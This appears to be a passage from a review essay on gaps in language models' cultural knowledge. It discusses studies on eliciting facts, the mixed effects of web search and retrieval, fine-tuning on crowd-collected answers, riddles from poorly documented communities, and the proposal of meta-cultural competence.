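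GPT-4.5 succeeded on 18 of the 25 Indonesian questions and 12 of the 25 Nigerian ones. The hints did not give the answers away, so these successes count as elicitation, although some of the improvement may come from using a larger model. Ziems and colleagues estimated GPT-4.5's recall at 90 percent for Indonesia and 84 percent for Nigeria, assuming that it could also recall everything GPT-4o had recalled.

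None of these figures measures how much of a culture a model lacks. Annotators were told to focus on knowledge that AI lacked, the tool highlighted the model's uncertain answers, and annotators earned bonuses for writing more new material. The sample therefore contains more gaps than a random selection of Javanese or Igbo customs would. The sample is also biased in the other direction, because all the annotators had internet access and enough English to work on Upwork. People without either may know customs that models are even less likely to have learned.

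### Are the missing facts also missing from the web?

When Ziems and colleagues gave GPT-4o web search, its recall of the free answers fell from 65.9 to 61.9 percent for Indonesia and from 69.7 to 54.8 percent for Nigeria. The Nigerian drop is probably not due to chance, though the Indonesian one could be. Ziems and colleagues conclude that the data are "Google-proof", meaning a model cannot easily find them online.

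The drop for Nigeria is a reason to doubt that conclusion. GPT-4o could already produce many of these facts from memory, so it must have learned them from text somewhere. Search apparently changed how it answered, and the researchers suggest searching steered the model toward the best-known customs. A model that searches badly will miss facts even when they are online. Having people search for each answer by hand would be a better test.

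*MSQA* shows that information can be on the web and still be hard to find. Its annotators supplied at least one authoritative source, with a web address, for every question. But a standard web search added only 4 to 5 points for GPT-5.2 and ByteDance's Doubao-2.0-lite, and nothing for DeepSeek-V3.2, which stayed at 18.5 percent. An audit found direct evidence in English for only 43 of the 913 non-English questions, so the search often had to find a local source.

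In another comparison from the same study, translating the questions into English without any search raised the score from 21.1 to 25.5. Searching in the original language raised it to 25.9, and doing both raised it to 25.8. Translation adds no outside facts, so on these questions a simple form of elicitation helped about as much as retrieval.

### Training on the collected answers

Ziems and colleagues also fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on the human answers and on pairs of better and worse answers. The table shows its accuracy, in percent, on two existing tests.

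| Training data | BLEnD, Nigeria | BLEnD, Indonesia | CulturalBench, Nigeria | CulturalBench, Indonesia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.0 | 66.5 | 50.0 | 46.2 |
| Answers to fixed questions | 59.3 | 73.2 | 50.0 | 65.4 |
| Free answers | 62.5 | 73.6 | 63.6 | 65.4 |

The paper's headline gain is 19.2 points, from 46.2 to 65.4 percent on CulturalBench for Indonesia. That test had only 26 questions, so the gain is five more correct answers. Training on the answers to fixed questions produced the same gain. The gains of 6.5 and 7.1 points on BLEnD are more reliable because they were measured on more than 16,000 questions per country.

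Even those gains may not come from new facts. The collection has 521 free answers for Nigeria and 586 for Indonesia, which are unlikely to cover most of BLEnD's questions. The base model also had no prior training in following instructions, so it may have improved partly by learning how to answer questions. Qwen2-7B, which started with higher scores, gained only 0.6 points on BLEnD for Nigeria and lost 1.1 for Indonesia after the same training. The study has no comparison with similar training data on a non-cultural topic, which would show how much of Llama's gain came from the cultural content.

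### When search helps

Retrieval-augmented generation finds passages related to a question and adds them to the prompt. Because the passages supply knowledge, an improvement in the model's answers is usually a sign that it lacked the fact or had trouble recalling it.

*Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Kinney and colleagues, 2025) compared passages from Google search with passages from the researchers' own collection of about 468,000 short texts on culture. They tested both sources with Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the collection also with GPT-4o-mini and OLMo 2 7B. Search gave Gemini its best results on both BLEnD and NormAd. On BLEnD's questions about Ethiopia, Gemini's accuracy rose from 60.3 to 74.2 percent with search, but only to 62.9 percent with the collection.

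One of those questions asks for Ethiopia's most popular sports team and offers "coffee", LG Twins, Persepolis and Real Madrid. Gemini chose Real Madrid without search, but with search it correctly chose "coffee", which refers to the club Ethiopian Coffee. Some versions that used the researchers' own collection also got this right, although none of the retrieved passages mentioned the club. In one case, the only passage was about Ethiopian sport in general. It may have triggered knowledge the model had already stored, or just steered it away from the three foreign teams. Retrieval can therefore improve an answer without supplying the relevant fact.

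Search made Gemini considerably more likely to choose a stereotyped nationality when the only correct answer was to say it was unsure. A question might describe someone as "a fighter", for example, and ask whether the person is Albanian, Afghan, Filipino or Guyanese. The researchers suspect that web pages reinforced the stereotypes. Having search results may also have made the model less likely to say it was unsure.

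Ninety evaluators, nine from each of ten countries, also rated how culturally informed stories set in their own country seemed. Neither kind of retrieval changed the ratings significantly, and the study was large enough to detect all but fairly small effects. For a story about a meal in Mexico, both kinds added specific dishes and games that the version without retrieval lacked. But with search, Gemini sometimes summarised the topic instead of telling a story, which lowered its ratings.

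Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues distinguished knowing facts about a culture from writing like someone who has lived in it, and found that retrieval helped mainly with the first. This fits the finding that models put errors into stories about India even though they could often answer questions about the same facts. The models were small and are now old, and all the tests were in English, so newer systems may write better stories from what they retrieve.

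Search does not always help newer models, though. *MINERVA-Cultural* (2026) found that it helped GPT-5 only slightly on questions about videos, where the main difficulty was recognising what the video showed. *CulturalRiddles* (Nguyen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that search made GPT-5.5 much worse at riddles that people had written about their own communities.

| Test | Model | Without search (%) | With search (%) |
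|---|---|---|---|
| Free answers from Indonesians | GPT-4o | 65.9 | 61.9 |
| Free answers from Nigerians | GPT-4o | 69.7 | 54.8 |
| Multiple choice about Ethiopia | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 60.3 | 74.2 |
| Questions about videos | GPT-5 | 42.2 | 44.8 |
| Riddles | GPT-5.5 | 76.3 | 64.5 |

The riddles help explain the losses. One from Kenya asks for the "home of the Lunatic Express". The answer is the Railway Museum in Nairobi, but several models answered with the Uganda Railway, which is what the nickname refers to. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that search strengthens such familiar associations. They had asked for riddles that a single search would not solve, so we can learn little from their result about plain factual questions.

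A search can also return material from the wrong culture. *CORAL* (2026) notes that rewording a query does not help if the relevant local evidence is absent or if globally common sources crowd it out. Specialised collections may avoid some of these problems. *Injecting Knowledge from Social Science Journals to Improve Indonesian Cultural Understanding* (2026) extracted cultural facts from Indonesian journals and retrieved them for questions about Indonesia. For most models, retrieval worked better when the model first drafted an answer and used it as the search query, and this method worked best for stronger models. A model may therefore need some knowledge of a custom to retrieve more about it.

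### Knowledge that few people have written down

Stepanyan, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Cultural Resources for Improving Generative Models*, collected the names of dishes, clothes, festivals, landmarks and other cultural items from 29 countries, in 20 languages. They first extracted items from Wikidata. Then they had Gemini 1.5 Pro list up to 300 more per country and topic, and local annotators checked the 30 percent that were least popular in web searches. Finally, they asked people in nine countries to name dishes, clothes and festivals.

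This last step added about 200 items per topic that the first two had not found. Some are probably missing from Gemini's parameters, since it had many earlier chances to list them, but a list that stops at 300 will also leave out items that the parameters contain. Asking Gemini directly about each new item would have helped to show which were missing from its parameters.

The researchers instead tested what newer models mention when a prompt names no country, such as one asking for dishes to recommend to a chef. American items appeared in 63 percent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers, Indonesian items in 6 percent and Iranian items in 3 percent. Stepanyan and colleagues say this measures what models bring up by default, not everything they know.

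*A Unified Framework to Quantify Cultural Intelligence of AI* (2026) describes some cultural knowledge as "offline", meaning that it is absent from web-scale data and researchers can only get it from communities. The data claim is hardest to dispute for this knowledge, which web search cannot find either.

It is unknown how much knowledge is of this kind, but the riddles give some idea of where it might matter. The collection has 6,191 riddles from 62 communities. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 79.4 percent overall, but no model solved more than 22 percent of those in Lumasaba, a language of Uganda, or Mongondow, a language of Indonesia. Translating the riddles of five of the hardest communities into English closed only about a fifth of the gap between them and communities with plenty of text online. So weak command of the language does not seem to be the main problem, though translation can also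 remove clues.

These low scores do not prove that the facts were never written down. A riddle tests reasoning as well as knowledge, and nearly half of the writers who answered a survey had tried their riddles on AI tools to judge the difficulty. Most thought their riddles relied on common or regional knowledge, and only 3 percent expected them to need niche knowledge. Still, there may be little online about things a community regards as common knowledge.

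### Learning about a culture during the conversation

Saha, Pandey and Choudhury (2025) argue in *Meta-Cultural Competence* that developers should worry less about how much cultural knowledge a model stores and more about how it deals with a culture it does not know, an ability they call meta-cultural competence.

To make their case, they extend a thought experiment by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, in which an octopus taps an underwater telegraph cable between two islands and learns to imitate the people who use it without understanding what they mean. In the new version, two pairs of friends use the cable, each with its own shared past. A third pair then arrives, and one of them asks to talk to the other. The octopus has never seen how this pair communicates.

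It could refuse to serve the newcomers, or answer them with the old patterns, which Saha and colleagues compare to hallucination. It could also stop at fixed intervals to learn new patterns, as developers do when they fine-tune models on cultural data, but more pairs may arrive at any time. The best strategy is to notice that a pattern is new, keep the conversation going and learn quickly from it. Real cultures pose the same problem. They change, and any combination of region, age, religion or occupation can form one, so no dataset will cover them all.

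Saha and colleagues divide this ability in an AI system into two parts. The first, variational awareness, is knowing that customs differ, even without knowing each one. The second, explication and negotiation, is telling the user what the system assumes and asking for the information it lacks. *Defining Cultural Capabilities for AI Evaluation* (2026) describes meta-cultural competence in its review of earlier work, but its own taxonomy has three other levels: cultural awareness, sensitivity and competence. *A Unified Framework to Quantify Cultural Intelligence of AI* comes closer to variational awareness, because it proposes testing whether a model recognises that a question has no single global answer.

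To measure variational awareness, Saha and colleagues use the uncertainty of a model's answer:

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

People drive on the right in about two thirds of countries and on the left in the rest. If a question does not name a country, the uncertainty should therefore be about 0.92. Once it names Kenya, the uncertainty should fall to 0. The score is the average fall over a set of countries *C*:

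Δ = (1 / |*C*|) Σ_c [*H*(no country named) − *H*(country *c* named)]

A small demonstration tested Llama 3.1 8B with 25 questions and five countries. The average was slightly positive for the United States (0.09), negative for the other four, and lowest for Iran (−0.29). Naming Iran reduced the model's uncertainty on only 24 percent of the questions.

The measure does not fully separate awareness from knowledge. If a model has not learned which side Kenyans drive on, it will stay uncertain after the question names Kenya, which lowers its score. But a model that is confidently wrong about every country would score well.

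Current models rarely recognise gaps in their knowledge of a culture, at least on the riddles. Nguyen and colleagues told models to answer "I don't know" if they did not know, but models did so in only 0.8 percent of the responses scored by rules or by people, and no model exceeded 3.81 percent. *MSQA* found that when most models reported more than 90 percent confidence, they were right only 20 to 50 percent of the time.

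In the same study, Claude Opus 4.7 gave no definite answer 38.8 percent of the time, compared with 17.8 percent for Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7 gave fewer wrong answers (21.7 percent against 34.1) but also fewer right ones (39.5 percent against 48.1).

The main weakness in Saha and colleagues' position is that many users cannot supply the missing knowledge. Suppose someone who has just moved to Indonesia hosts a birthday party and asks whether to open a present at once. A model with good variational awareness would account for differences in custom by asking where the party is. But it would then need information about the Indonesian custom, which the newcomer doesn't have. A web search might help, but it is least reliable for customs with little text online.

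Saha and colleagues accept that it may be practical in the short term for developers to simply pursue more knowledge, but they call this short-sighted because it will not scale to every culture. Their alternative works best when users ask about their own culture, since they can answer the model's questions. However, people from poorly documented cultures would have to explain more.
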